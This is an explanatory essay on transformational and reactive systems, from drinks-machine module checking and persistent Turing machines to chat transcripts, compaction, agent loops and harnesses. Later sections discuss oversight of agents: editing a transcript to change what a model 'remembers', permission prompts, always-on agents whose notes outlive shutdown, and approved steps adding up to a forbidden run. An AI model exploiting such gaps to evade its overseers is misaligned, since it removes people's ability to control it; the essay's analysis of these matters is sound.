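*Module Checking*, by Kupferman and Vardi, uses two drinks machines, taken from Hoare, to show how much can depend on what lies outside the boundary. One machine repeatedly boils water and then chooses coffee or tea itself, with no outside influence on the choice. The other boils water, asks the customer to choose, and serves what the customer chose. A diagram of everything that can happen, with a branch at each choice, is identical for the two. It's always possible for the first machine to serve tea eventually, but this isn't true of the second, because every customer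 from now on might want coffee. Kupferman and Vardi point out that the checking software of the time ignored who makes the choice, so it reported that serving tea eventually was always possible for both.

Whether the machine makes all the choices or its environment makes some of them matters only for some requirements. "The machine never serves a drink before boiling the water" is a claim about every possible run, so it is true of both machines or of neither. The two machines can differ on requirements that something should remain possible. For one common logic for stating such requirements, the time needed to check a machine that makes all its own choices grows in proportion to the length of the requirement. When the environment makes some of the choices, the time can grow exponentially.

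Kupferman and Vardi's *Module Checking Revisited* defines a closed system as one with no input variables. The machine that asks becomes part of a closed system if we enlarge the boundary to include its customers. The answer we get is then true of the larger system, but the description has to cover the customers' tastes. A sandwich machine that offers ham, for example, may never serve any in a vegetarian village. Someone selling only the machine still has to know what it will do for any customer.

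The description of a machine depends as much on what an observer can see as on the boundary. Berry's example is Unix. Its core may be internally deterministic, but users don't know how it shares out the processor, so to them the same commands can give different results when other people are using the machine. An observer may also see more than the designer intended. A password check that compares letters one by one and stops at the first mismatch returns only yes or no, but someone who times it precisely enough can also learn how many letters matched before it stopped, and use this to choose the next guess.

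It is a mistake to assume that an answer for one boundary holds for another. A server may keep running even though every one of its request handlers ends. Similarly, testing the sort's workers separately by comparing their first and last states may not work, even though the sort itself returns a list and stops.

### Four questions to ask

To decide which description fits, one can ask:

1. What is inside the boundary, and over what stretch of time?
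2. Who or what supplies the inputs?
3. Can the system's outputs affect its later inputs during that time?
4. Is there a final result, after which the system does nothing more?

| System | Source of inputs | Can outputs affect later inputs? | Final result? | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sort, for one list | whoever calls it | no | yes | transformational |
| Worker A in that sort | the caller and worker B | yes | yes | reactive |
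| A web server, for a month | browsers | yes | no | reactive |
| One request handler, running alone | the server | no | yes | transformational |
| A compiler, for one run | the programmer | no | yes | transformational |
| A compiler watching a folder, for an afternoon | the programmer | yes | no | reactive |

Worker A has a final result but is still reactive, because the answer to question 3 is yes. When the environment is unknown, the cautious answer to that question is yes, since Kupferman and Vardi's machines must satisfy their specifications whoever the customers are.

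The answer to both of the last two questions can be no. A thermometer that reports the temperature of a greenhouse every minute never finishes, and its reports don't change the temperature. Its description must cover its whole run, but because there is no feedback, it only needs to relate the sequence of temperatures to the sequence of reports. If the gardener uses the reports to control a heater, they affect later readings, and the answer to question 3 becomes yes even though the thermometer hasn't changed.

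## What memory between steps adds

A bookshop's web server can avoid selling the last copy of a book twice if the stock count persists from one request handler to the next. In much reactive software, a step likewise terminates, some state remains, and a loop runs the step again.

### A step function and its loop

A single function can describe the step. It takes the current state and the next input, and returns a new state and an output:

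```
step(state, input) = (new state, output)
```

A step function together with a starting state is a Mealy machine, named after George Mealy, who described it in 1955. Textbooks usually allow only finitely many states, but the idea works without that limit, and what follows drops it. The loop is the same for every step function:

```
state := start
repeat forever:
    wait for an input
    (state, output) := step(state, input)
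    send the output
```

The running-total component that turns 3, 4, 5 into 3, 7, 12 is a Mealy machine. Its state is the total so far, starting at 0, and step(s, i) = (s + i, s + i). Each call is strictly transformational, since state 7 and input 5 always give 12. But someone who sees only the inputs and outputs will see 5 produce 12 on one occasion and something else on another.

Running the step function in a loop, with each step passing its state to the next, gives a function from input streams to output streams. The first output depends on the starting state and the first input. The second depends on the second input and the state left by the first step, which depends only on the starting state and the first input. In general, for a fixed starting state, the nth output depends only on the first n inputs. Mathematicians call a function on streams causal if it has this property. A function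 whose first output is 1 if a 7 will ever arrive and 0 otherwise is not causal, so no such loop can compute it.

Conversely, every causal function has a step function. Let the state be the list of all inputs so far. Each step adds the new input to the list and returns the output that the causal function assigns to that list. Storing the whole list is usually wasteful. To compute a running total, for example, the state can be a single number, because two histories with the same total produce the same outputs when followed by the same inputs. The state only needs to distinguish histories that could lead to different outputs later.

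### A Turing machine whose work tape survives

So far the step can be any function, including one that no program could compute. We can rule this out by requiring a Turing machine to carry out each step. A Turing machine, the idealised computer Alan Turing described in 1936, follows a finite list of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. In the usual setup, the input is on the tape at the start, and the machine leaves its output there when it halts.

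Goldin and Wegner introduced the persistent Turing machine in *Persistence as a Form of Interaction* (1998). Goldin, Smolka and Wegner presented the theory in a 2001 workshop paper, and Goldin, Smolka and colleagues presented it in a longer journal article, *Turing Machines, Transition Systems, and Interaction* (2004). The machine has three tapes, for input, work and output. A macrostep is one complete Turing-machine computation, which begins with a new input and a blank output tape and ends when the machine halts with an output. The work tape keeps its contents from one macrostep to the next.

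*Persistent Computations of Turing Machines* describes a macrostep with two functions of the input and the work tape. One gives the tape's new contents and the other gives the output. Together they form a step function whose state is the work tape.

Goldin's usual example is a telephone answering machine, whose work tape holds the recorded messages. It has three commands:

- "record" followed by a message adds the message to the tape and outputs "ok".
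- "play" outputs the contents of the tape and leaves them in place.
- "erase" blanks the tape and outputs "done".

| Input | Work tape before | Work tape after | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| record "Ring Ann" | blank | Ring Ann | ok |
| play | Ring Ann | Ring Ann | Ring Ann |
| record "Buy milk" | Ring Ann | Ring Ann, Buy milk | ok |
| play | Ring Ann, Buy milk | Ring Ann, Buy milk | Ring Ann, Buy milk |
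| erase | Ring Ann, Buy milk | blank | done |
| play | blank | blank | nothing |

The input "play" occurs three times and gives a different output each time, although nothing in the machine is random. A table from inputs to outputs would have to list every possible set of messages beside "play". Adding the tape's contents to the input side of the table leaves only one output for each row.

A macrostep may never halt. If one doesn't, Goldin, Smolka and Wegner put the machine in a special state that it never leaves, where it responds to every later input with the same symbol for "no answer".

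### Wiping the tape

An amnesic machine is the same device, except that its work tape is blank at the start of every macrostep. An amnesic answering machine would reply "ok" to each recording but have nothing to play back. Some machines lose nothing without memory between steps, such as one that squares each number it receives and doesn't need the earlier numbers.

Goldin and her co-authors proved that amnesic machines are strictly less expressive than persistent ones, which means that persistent machines can produce every behaviour that amnesic machines can, and some others. A persistent machine can behave like an amnesic one by erasing its own tape at the start of each macrostep. Their example of a behaviour that amnesic machines can't produce is a machine that returns the first bit of its previous input, or 1 if there was no previous input.

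| Macrostep | Input | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

A deterministic amnesic machine fails at macrostep 3. It has the same input and the same blank tape as at macrostep 2, so it must give the same output, but the table requires a different one.

An amnesic machine that makes arbitrary choices could answer 0 with 1 on one occasion and with 0 on another, but any amnesic machine that can produce the run in the table can also produce runs that the required machine cannot. If it can answer 0 with 0 at macrostep 3, it can also do so at macrostep 1, because it is in the same condition at the start of each. The required machine never does this, because its first output is always 1.

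The proof assumes that each input contains only the new bit. If the environment also sends the previous bit, an amnesic machine can do the task. An amnesic machine can replace any persistent machine in the same way. It writes the contents of its work tape into its output, and the environment returns them with the next input, much as chat software resends the transcript to a language model. Together, the amnesic machine and whatever stores the tape contents behave like the persistent machine, even though the amnesic machine itself retains nothing between steps.

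### How long an observer has to watch

Two amnesic machines that can do the same things in a single macrostep have the same possible runs, because every run of an amnesic machine is a string of macrosteps, any of which could have come first.

No fixed number of macrosteps is enough to tell every pair of different persistent machines apart. Goldin, Smolka and Wegner describe a series of counters that ignore their inputs. The first outputs a single 1 and then 0 forever, the second outputs two 1s and then 0 forever, and so on. Counter 1,000 and counter 1,001 give identical outputs for 1,000 macrosteps and differ at the next one.

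Two machines can have the same possible outputs over every finite length and still differ. Suppose one machine first chooses an arbitrary whole number n, with no upper limit, then outputs n 1s followed by 0s forever. A second machine can do the same, but it can also choose to output 1s forever. Any finite record of the second machine could also have come from the first, with a large enough n. But the first machine must eventually output a 0, while the second need not. This is a difference in liveness, so no amount of watching is certain to reveal it.

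### Is interaction more powerful than algorithms?

The Church-Turing thesis states, roughly, that Turing machines can compute exactly what can be effectively computed (Boker and Dershowitz 2022). Since 1997, researchers have disputed whether interactive systems disprove the thesis, or something people confuse with it.

Peter Wegner, a computer scientist at Brown University, began this line of argument with *Why Interaction Is More Powerful Than Algorithms* (1997). He pointed out that the result of a request for a bank balance depends on deposits and withdrawals that the account can't predict or control, and concluded that algorithms cannot express the behaviour of airline reservation systems and other systems embedded in the world. In *Interactive Foundations of Computing* (1998) he explained that no finite string supplied at the start can express an interaction. Goldin and Wegner then argued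 that persistent machines are more expressive than Turing machines, measuring expressiveness by the behaviour an observer can see. Later they rejected as a myth the claim that no model of computation can be more expressive than Turing's, which they called the strong Church-Turing thesis, and said that Turing never meant it.

The strength of this claim depends on what "powerful" means. Wegner's 1998 paper counts even an interactive identity machine, which only passes its input through, as more powerful than a Turing machine. Suppose a user types in the correct answers to a series of questions that no program can settle. The identity machine then outputs a stream that no Turing machine could produce alone, but only by copying what the user typed.

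Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are There New Models of Computation?*, reply to a later paper by Wegner and Eugene Eberbach. They turn an ordinary Turing machine into a persistent one with a small change. Where the ordinary machine would halt, the altered one returns to its starting state, keeps the contents of its work tape and reads more input. The result is still a Turing machine, though one that doesn't halt, so they conclude that persistent machines are not a new model of computation. They also note that Turing's 1950 test of machine intelligence has a computer converse with a person, and that Turing saw no need for a new kind of machine to do this.

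In their other argument, a person teaches a computer through a teletype while a paper tape records every keystroke. If the tape is then fed to a second, identical computer running the same program, that computer goes through the same states and gives the same outputs. They conclude that the difference between typed input and a tape prepared in advance is trivial.

Goldin, Smolka and Wegner had already answered a similar objection in 2001, saying that the inputs arise during the interaction and can't be known in advance. A caller who plays back her messages may then decide to erase them, and a tape of her inputs exists only after she has decided. This seems right, but it doesn't support the claim about power. The replay shows that an ordinary computation produced the machine's half of the conversation, and the half it could not have produced in advance came from the caller.

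Cockshott and Michaelson make this more exact with a limit on information. They consider a computer with a blank disk and a program on a chip that holds 2¹⁹ bits, or 64 kilobytes. If the computer takes no input, the information on its disk and in its output cannot exceed 2¹⁹ + 1 bits, however long it runs. It may fill the disk, but only with what that short program generates. A keyboard or a network connection removes the limit, because information can come in from outside. They grant that, to that extent, the distinction between isolated and interactive machines has some practical validity.

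Some of Wegner's later claims are much stronger. In *Computational Completeness*, Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin hold that interaction machines can accept arbitrary languages, meaning any sets of strings. A counting argument shows that this can't be true of finite programs by themselves. Programs are finite texts, so they can all be put in one numbered list, and Cantor showed that no such list can cover all the sets of strings. Most languages therefore have no program that accepts them, and a machine that accepts one of them must get the missing information from somewhere else, such as its inputs or an infinite supply of components.

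In *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, Aaronson calls the case against the Church-Turing thesis a simple misunderstanding and parodies it by proposing a machine that beats Turing's because it can also toast bread. The parody is fair to the claim about computability but a bit unfair to the rest, because the order of inputs and outputs, unlike toast, belongs in a theory of software. *We should only expect to find the Computational Mind beyond the scope of the Church Turing Thesis* takes a middle position. It accepts that no mechanism can compute a function that no Turing machine can compute, but holds that the way a standard Turing machine operates is too narrow to cover everything machines do when they compute.

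### Interaction in the middle of a computation

Other researchers have built interaction into the Turing machine without claiming to have refuted anything. *Reactive Turing Machines* (Baeten, Luttik and van Tilburg, 2011) drops the classical assumptions that all the input is there at the beginning, that the computation terminates, and that the output appears only at the end. It does this by labelling each move of the machine. A label either stands for an action that the environment can observe, such as receiving a symbol on a channel, or marks the move as internal. A classical Turing machine is then a reactive one whose moves are all internal.

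A persistent machine takes input only at the start of a macrostep and gives output only at the end, while a reactive Turing machine can exchange information with its environment at any move. For example, suppose a program asks "Delete 40 files?" halfway through a job and waits for the answer. On a reactive machine this is a single computation, but on a persistent machine it takes two macrosteps, with a note of the unfinished job kept on the work tape between them.

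Baeten and colleagues call a behaviour executable if some reactive Turing machine can exhibit it, by analogy with a computable function. They show that these machines are at least as expressive as persistent Turing machines, and that one machine can simulate several that run in parallel and communicate. They also give an example of a behaviour that no reactive Turing machine can exhibit.

In *The Turing Machine Model Extended with Interaction*, a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, Erkens compares the two models and prefers the reactive one. One reason is that a program can always work out which moves a reactive machine could make next. It can't always do this for a persistent machine's macrosteps, because that would require deciding whether a computation halts.

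Baeten's example in ERCIM News is an automatic pilot, which cannot know the weather along the route beforehand but can react to it during the flight. He writes that a Turing machine cannot fly an aeroplane but a computer can. Cockshott and Michaelson could accept this claim, since an ordinary Turing machine could still compute each adjustment from the readings so far.

### What both sides can accept

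The same point holds for every deterministic persistent machine. An ordinary Turing machine that has the first n inputs from the start can compute the persistent machine's nth output. It starts with a blank work tape, runs the first macrostep on the first input, keeps the tape, runs the second on the second input, and continues to the nth. So if a persistent machine could work out from its inputs whether any given program halts, an ordinary machine could too, and Turing proved that none can.

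Memory therefore changes which behaviours are possible, but not which functions a single step can compute. The theorem about amnesic machines is consistent with this, because both kinds of machine it compares perform an ordinary Turing-machine computation at each step. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a wider range of behaviours should be called "power".

Memory can also save computation. A program that keeps a running total of 1,000 numbers does one addition for each number. An amnesic program whose environment resends the whole list so far with each new number has to add it up from the beginning every time, which takes 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 additions to produce the same outputs.

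## Chat models and agent loops

A language model is a program that continues text. Each call to one is a terminating computation that takes a text and returns a text. Chat products and coding agents make many such calls. Between calls, ordinary software stores text, assembles the next input and acts on the replies. Whether one of these products is transformational or reactive depends mostly on that software.

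### One call to a model

A model works on tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a piece of text, often a word or part of one. Given a list of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software that runs the model draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the list and repeats the process. It stops when it draws a token that marks the end of the reply, or when it reaches a length limit.

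Suppose a reply starts with "Yes" with probability 0.7 and "No" with probability 0.3. A full stop (0.9) or an exclamation mark (0.1) follows "Yes", and a full stop always follows "No". The complete reply is then "Yes." with probability 0.63, "No." with probability 0.3 and "Yes!" with probability 0.07. One call is therefore a function from an input text to a probability distribution over replies. It fits the definition of a transformational system, just as a program that flips coins does.

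The length limit guarantees that the call ends. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* give a maximum of 128,000 tokens for a reply from Claude Fable 5.2, one of the company's Claude models, which came out in November 2026. Developers can set lower limits. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* has an example in which a model answers a multiple-choice question under a limit of one token. The reply is the letter C, and a separate field shows that the limit ended it. A longer answer would have been cut off, so a program that uses the reply needs to check that field.

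By default, one call to a model passes no information to the next. Anthropic describes its interface as stateless, and OpenAI tells developers that each text-generation request is "independent and stateless". A call also doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training produced.

A chat model's bad answer is harder to reproduce than one from Hoare's division program, because sending the same input again may produce a different answer. Developers could once reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature, but according to the Anthropic release notes, requests to Claude Haiku 5.5 that include this setting can fail. It therefore helps to save the bad answer as well as the input for later investigation.

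### A chat is a call plus a transcript

A chat works because the software resends the conversation to the model with each new message. Suppose someone asks for a dinner for six, one of whom is allergic to nuts, and the model suggests risotto. She then asks for a shopping list, and finally what main course it suggested at the start. Her three messages are 20, 30 and 10 tokens long, and the first two replies are 100 and 200.

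| Call | New message | What the call receives | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 + 100 + 30 = 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 10 | 150 + 200 + 10 = 360 | "Risotto" |

The user has typed 60 tokens, but the three calls have received 530 in total, since each call includes the earlier conversation. The third call can answer because its 360 tokens include the mention of risotto. In this arrangement, an amnesic machine gets its own work tape back from its environment at every step.

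The amount of text sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. If every exchange adds 150 tokens, a conversation of 100 exchanges is 15,000 tokens long, but the model receives up to 757,500 tokens over all the calls. Providers reduce the cost by storing some of the calculations from earlier calls. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that this works only when the new input begins with exactly the same text as the earlier input. Reusing the calculations makes a call faster and cheaper without changing the text the model works from.

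Some services store the transcript for the developer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a program asks for a joke, then sends only a request to explain why it is funny and an identifier for the earlier response. OpenAI keeps such responses for 30 days by default, but its separate conversation records have no such limit. Anthropic began testing a similar service on 2 November 2026 and deletes those conversations within an hour of their last use.

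From the developer's side, such a service has state, because the same message, "Explain why this is funny", gets a different answer depending on what the service has stored. The model call inside the service is unchanged. OpenAI still charges for all the earlier tokens in the chat as input, which fits with the model receiving the whole text each time. The storage has moved from the developer's computer to the provider's, and whether the system counts as stateless depends on whether its boundary includes the store.

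Each call in the dinner conversation is transformational, but the conversation as a whole is reactive, because each reply affects what the user types next and no reply is the final result. The programmer's afternoon of recompiling her code worked in much the same way.

### Changing what the model remembers

If only the transcript carries over between calls, anyone who can edit it can change what the model "remembers". If the developer replaces "risotto" with "lasagne" in the stored replies before the third call, the model will almost certainly answer "lasagne", because it has no other record to check. This needs no special access, since Anthropic tells developers that they can write earlier replies themselves.

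Some models produce blocks of reasoning before they answer, and the software calling the model sends these blocks back with the next request. Since November 2026, Anthropic has rejected requests to Claude Fable 5.2 that change an earlier message and then send back a reasoning block from a later turn. The service that receives the request performs this check, which does not give the model a memory. According to Anthropic, the check applies only to requests that contain reasoning blocks.

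Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, take these facts as a reason not to treat agents built on language models as normal agents. They argue that added context only carries text forward, so any apparent persistence depends on how someone selects, summarises or cuts the history. That is true of the model, but a chat system that includes its transcript has state in the same sense that a bank's computer system does. The bank's processor loses its contents when the power goes off, but the customers' balances survive because the system includes its disks. A transcript is easier to tamper with, though, than most people would expect of a memory.

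### Summaries and memory files

Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens in a request's input and reply combined. Several current Claude models have windows of a million tokens. If the window were only 400 tokens, the third call in the dinner conversation, with its 360 tokens of input, would leave 40 for the reply. The software could replace the first four messages, which total 350 tokens, with a 50-token summary, reducing the input to 60 tokens.

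Developers call this compaction. It loses nothing that matters for a running total, because later outputs depend only on that number. In a conversation, though, nobody knows in advance which details will matter. If the summary includes the dinner for six, the risotto and the finished shopping list but leaves out the allergy, a later call might suggest a walnut cake.

Anthropic warns in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, that compaction may lose specific instructions from early in a conversation. It advises developers to put lasting rules in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the software adds to every request. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compacts automatically when a conversation passes a set length. According to Bolin, the replacement includes an encrypted item that stands in for the earlier conversation, so people can't simply read it to find out what Codex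 has kept.

Other stored text outlasts the conversation. OpenAI introduced saved memories in ChatGPT in April 2024, so that a new conversation could start with facts from old ones. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* describes a later version that updates itself from past conversations, and reports that OpenAI admits users can't see everything it holds. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) say in *Loosely-Structured Software* that an agent's stored files are like a hard drive, and the text that the software assembles for each call is like working memory. The model works only from the text in the call, so a stored memory has no effect unless the software copies it in.

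If a chat system has memory, a description of it has to account for earlier conversations. If a user mentions in March that she is vegetarian and asks for a dinner suggestion in May, the May conversation alone doesn't determine the distribution of replies. Similarly, the payroll program that kept a private file from month to month produced output that depended on more than the current month's input.

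### The agent loop

A model's reply is text, so it can't change a file by itself. In an agent, the model can return a request such as "run the tests", and other software, called the harness, carries it out. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model. It compares the source code of eleven harnesses, mostly for coding, and finds that they all handle the same matters in some way, including which tools the model may request, what goes into each call, what needs permission and when to stop.

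The centre of a harness is a loop:

```
transcript := standing instructions + user's request
passes := 0
repeat:
    reply := model(transcript)
    add reply to transcript
    passes := passes + 1
    if reply requests no tool:    return reply
    result := run the requested tool
    add result to transcript
    if passes = limit:            return "stopped at the limit"
    if money spent ≥ budget:      return "stopped at the budget"
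```

The Anthropic documentation works through a request to fix some failing tests.

| Pass | The model's reply | What the harness adds to the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a request to run the tests | three failures |
| 2 | a request to read the code and the test file | their contents |
| 3 | a request to edit the code and run the tests again | all three tests pass |
| 4 | a report that the bug is fixed | nothing, because the loop ends |

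With a limit of two passes, the loop would stop before the edit. With a limit of three, the agent would fix the code and pass the tests but stop before writing its report. The user would get an error message about the limit, although the agent had correctly changed the file on her disk. A program that retries after every error might then restart the whole job on code that no longer needs fixing.

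An agent can also exceed its budget, because the harness can calculate the cost of a reply only after the reply arrives. An agent that has spent $0.95 of a $1.00 budget may make one more call for $0.20 and finish at $1.15.

If the developer sets neither limit, the loop runs until the model returns a reply with no tool request. Anthropic considers this fine for well-defined tasks but notes that a request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time.

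### A proof that the loop stops

Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, gives the loop a mathematical form. The work is a lambda calculus, a small formal language whose basic objects are functions, and it treats a model call as a function that takes a string and returns a string. The loop is a bounded fixpoint, written fixₙ, which is a function that may refer to itself at most n levels deep. It follows two rules, where e is one pass of the loop and v is the current text:

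```
fix₀ e v  →  v
fixₙ e v  →  e (fixₙ₋₁ e) v       for n > 0
```

In the second rule, the pass receives the current text and "the rest of the loop", whose allowance is one smaller. The pass can return an answer or give new text to the rest of the loop. When the allowance is 0, the first rule returns the current text. With n = 2, a loop in which every pass requests a tool runs one pass with allowance 2 and one with allowance 1, then returns the text it has reached.

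Liu proves by induction on n that the loop stops after at most n passes, provided that each model call and each tool call stops. The proof uses Turing's idea of a quantity that shrinks until it reaches zero. Liu's calculus covers only models that give one fixed reply to each input, but the result also holds for models whose replies are random, because the number of passes left falls by 1 whatever the reply.

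The condition about tools matters in practice because an agent that starts a web server and waits for it to finish will wait forever on its first pass, however small n is. Codex's tool for running commands therefore accepts a time limit for each one.

The bound of n passes also depends on each pass continuing the loop at most once, as in the ordinary agent loop. If every pass continued the loop twice, for example by running the rest of the loop and then running it again on the result, the agent would still stop, but it could take 2ⁿ − 1 passes, which is 1,048,575 when n = 20.

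In Liu's calculus, an agent finishes early by choosing a tool called "terminate", which returns its input unchanged. An agent without that tool always uses up its allowance. Under the first rule, the user then gets unfinished text with no label to distinguish it from a finished answer. Liu's introduction instead describes an allowance of 0 as an error, which is safer for someone relying on the output. The Agent SDK labels results from runs that hit a limit.

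Liu also derives a cost limit of $0.20 for twenty passes at $0.01 each. This limit holds only if $0.01 is the price of the most expensive call, which is usually the last because the transcript has grown. Someone who measured the first call in the dinner conversation, with 20 tokens, would badly underestimate the cost of the third, with 360.

Checking real agents against the calculus was harder than proving the theorem. Liu ran a checking tool on 835 agent configuration files from GitHub, and it marked 94.1% as incomplete. But only 54% of the tool's warnings were correct when it read the configuration files alone. In 46% of configurations, part of the agent's behaviour was defined in separate code, so the configuration file may not show whether the agent stops.

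### Loops with no guaranteed end

A bounded loop is guaranteed to stop, whatever the model replies. Whether an open-ended loop stops depends on the model's replies, though most of these loops probably do.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for agents whose loops have no effective bound. One of their cases is a program that keeps calling a model for as long as each reply includes a request for another web search. Each search adds text to the transcript, which goes into the next call. The loop ends if a reply includes no search request, but no counter or timer forces it to end, so Hou and colleagues do not count this exit as a bound.

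They scanned 6,549 repositories of agent code. Their tool reported 74 such loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. That is less than 1% of the repositories, though the scan finds only problems visible in the source code. Many tools for building agents already offer limits on the number of passes, but Hou and colleagues point out that developers sometimes leave these out, disable them or put them in the wrong place. For example, a limit of five retries on a single web search does not stop a model from requesting a thousand searches.

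If the transcript only grows, the context window eventually limits the number of passes because the transcript becomes too long to send, but reaching that limit is expensive. If each pass adds 2,000 tokens, a window of a million tokens fills after about 500 passes, and by then the calls have received about 250 million tokens. At the $8 per million that Anthropic charges for input to Claude Fable 5.2, that would cost about $2,000 before any discount for reused text. Compaction removes this limit because it keeps making room for more passes.

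Some loops are open-ended on purpose. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) sorts the loops people run with its coding agent by what starts and stops them. A person can set a goal, such as a speed score of 90 for a web page, with an instruction to stop after five tries. Each time the agent tries to finish, a second model checks whether the agent has met the goal and sends it back to work if not. A person can also schedule a routine that looks for new bug reports every hour. Each task in the routine ends when it meets its goal, but the routine "runs until you turn it off". It has the same structure as a web server, which keeps running after each request handler finishes.

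### A coding agent from two sides

The agent that fixed the tests, with a limit on its passes, can be treated as a system whose boundary encloses the model, the harness and a private copy of the code. The user supplies a request and the code at the start and receives changed code and a report at the end. If nobody else touches that copy during the run, nothing the agent does can affect what it receives from outside the boundary. The agent is then transformational toward its user, because a relation between what it receives at the start and what it returns at the end describes it adequately.

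If we draw the boundary around only the model and the harness, leaving the code and the test program outside, the agent is reactive toward the files, programs and websites it uses. Each test result depends on the edit the agent has just sent. The results on pass 3 of the transcript could not have been part of the input on pass 1, because the code they test did not yet exist. The agent resembles worker A in the sort, which had a final result but could reach it only by exchanging messages with B.

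Both descriptions are correct, but the report is the wrong output to check under the first one. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine. The closing message, such as "I added the file you asked for", mainly signals that the loop has ended and that the user has control again. The relation describing the agent has to include every file it can change, just as a proof about a division program has to mention the disk if the program can erase it.

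The transformational description depends on the agent working on a private copy. If the agent edits a live website, customers see the unfinished pages during the run, and their orders may affect what the agent reads next. If it sends an email on pass 2, the reply may arrive on pass 6. Keeping the transformational description would mean treating the customers and the people who answer emails as part of the system, and nobody can write down a starting state for them.

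An agent is also transformational toward its user only if she doesn't intervene during the run. Many harnesses ask for permission before risky actions. In Anthropic's toolkit, a refusal goes back to the model as the result of the tool request, and according to Anthropic the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A user who approves and refuses actions during the run is interacting with the agent, so the agent is reactive toward her as well. Someone supervising an agent would presumably want this, because a purely transformational agent offers no chance to intervene before the final report.

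An agent's run may resume even after it ends. Anthropic's toolkit gives each session an identifier, which a developer can supply later to restore the full transcript and continue. Over several sessions, the agent that finished and reported is taking part in an ongoing exchange.

### An agent that stays on

OpenClaw, a personal agent already in wide use in 2026, has no final report. Barbaste and colleagues describe it as a gateway that connects an agent to several channels, and include it as a contrast to the coding agents. According to Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, OpenClaw seemed unlike a chatbot partly because it had its own computer. People could run it on an always-on laptop or a rented server and let it create folders there.

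Suppose an owner asks such an agent on Monday to watch for cheap train tickets to Vienna. The harness runs a short agent loop, which saves a note and ends. On Tuesday a timer starts another loop, which reads the note, finds nothing below €40 and ends. On Wednesday a loop finds a ticket for €29 and messages the owner, who replies that she would rather travel on Friday. The next loop changes the note. Each loop ends within a few minutes and may have a strict limit on its passes, but the exchange as a whole has no last step.

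The notes persist here, while the transcripts of individual loops could be lost without much harm. Switching off the computer ends the current loop, but if the files survive, the agent will resume looking for tickets when someone switches the computer back on. Ending the task for good also means deleting the note, and if the agent has spent months creating folders, it may be difficult to find every note that matters.

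The reactive description applies even if the agent only sends messages, because what it tells its owner about trains affects what she asks for next.

The table puts the cases together.

| System | Boundary | What persists | What ends it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model call | the model, for one request | nothing | an end-of-reply token or the length limit | transformational |
| A chat | model and chat software, for one conversation | the transcript | the user stops writing | reactive |
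| A chat service with memory | the same, over months | transcripts and memories | the user stops using it | reactive |
| A coding agent with a limit on passes, toward its user | model, harness and a private copy of the code | the changed code | a final report or the limit | transformational |
| The same agent, toward its files and tests | model and harness | the transcript | a final report or the limit | reactive |
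| A coding agent with no limit, toward its user | model, harness and a private copy of the code | the changed code | a reply with no tool request, if one comes | transformational, but may never stop |
| An always-on personal agent | model, harness and its computer | notes and other files | the owner switches it off | reactive |

Most of the reactive systems in the table are what Berry calls interactive, because the user or the test program waits for the computer.

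### Are the weights the AI?

Someone might object that the table classifies the wrong thing. On this view, the AI is the weights, because they hold all the learned ability, and the rest is ordinary software. Each call that uses the weights terminates, so the AI itself is always transformational.

The source code partly supports this objection. The smallest harness that Barbaste and colleagues studied has about 100 lines and gives the model one tool, which runs commands. Its reported scores on a standard software-repair test are in the same range as those of systems about a thousand times as large, although the comparison mixes models and dates. This suggests that much of an agent's skill at these tasks comes from the model.

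But a model's weights are a file of numbers, and even a single call needs a program to run them. The effects a user notices, such as a deleted folder or a message sent to the wrong person, depend on which tools the harness offers and what it allows without the user's approval. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent built on a language model as the model together with its harness, and cites evidence that redesigning the interface to the computer can greatly improve results with the same model.

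People who oversee such systems also need the wider boundary. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, recount that users of Anthropic's research agent complained that it missed information that was easy to find. The developers couldn't tell whether the cause was poor search queries, a bad choice of sources or a failing tool. They found the faults only after they began recording what the whole system did during a run, which even a perfect record of the weights would not have shown.

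The objection is still useful when the system boundary is drawn around a single model call. Facts about single calls remain true inside any harness, just as a proof about a compiler remains true when the compiler reruns each time a file changes. But those facts don't carry over to the larger system. If a developer puts a model that has only ever answered questions into the 100-line loop, its weights don't change, but the resulting system can run commands on a computer.

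## Why acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable run

A person who reads every reply a model gives in an agent loop, and approves each one for good reasons, might still have refused the run as a whole. She judges each step from input to output, but some of what she cares about depends on the order of the steps or on what they add up to.

### A confidential file and an email

An office assistant may read confidential files because people ask it for summaries, and it may send email because it arranges meetings. Once it has read a confidential file, its employer forbids it to send email until a person approves. In the runs below, "read" means reading a confidential file.

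| Events, in order | Does the run obey the rule? |
|---|---|
| send, read | yes |
| read, send | no |
| read, approve, send | yes |
| approve, read, send | no |
| read, approve, read, send | no |

The top two runs consist of the same two steps, and the assistant is allowed to take each step. A list of permitted steps isn't enough to distinguish the runs because it leaves out the order, as does the input-output table for Brock and Ackerman's components. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives a similar case, in which an agent reads an internal document containing credentials and then sends an email.

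To write the rule in temporal logic, we need one more operator, W, pronounced "unless". The formula p W q is true at a given moment if p holds from then until q happens, or forever if q never happens.

```
□(read → ((not send) W approve))
```

In the last run of the table, the approval lifts the restriction that the first read imposed. The second read imposes it again, and the email goes out without a new approval.

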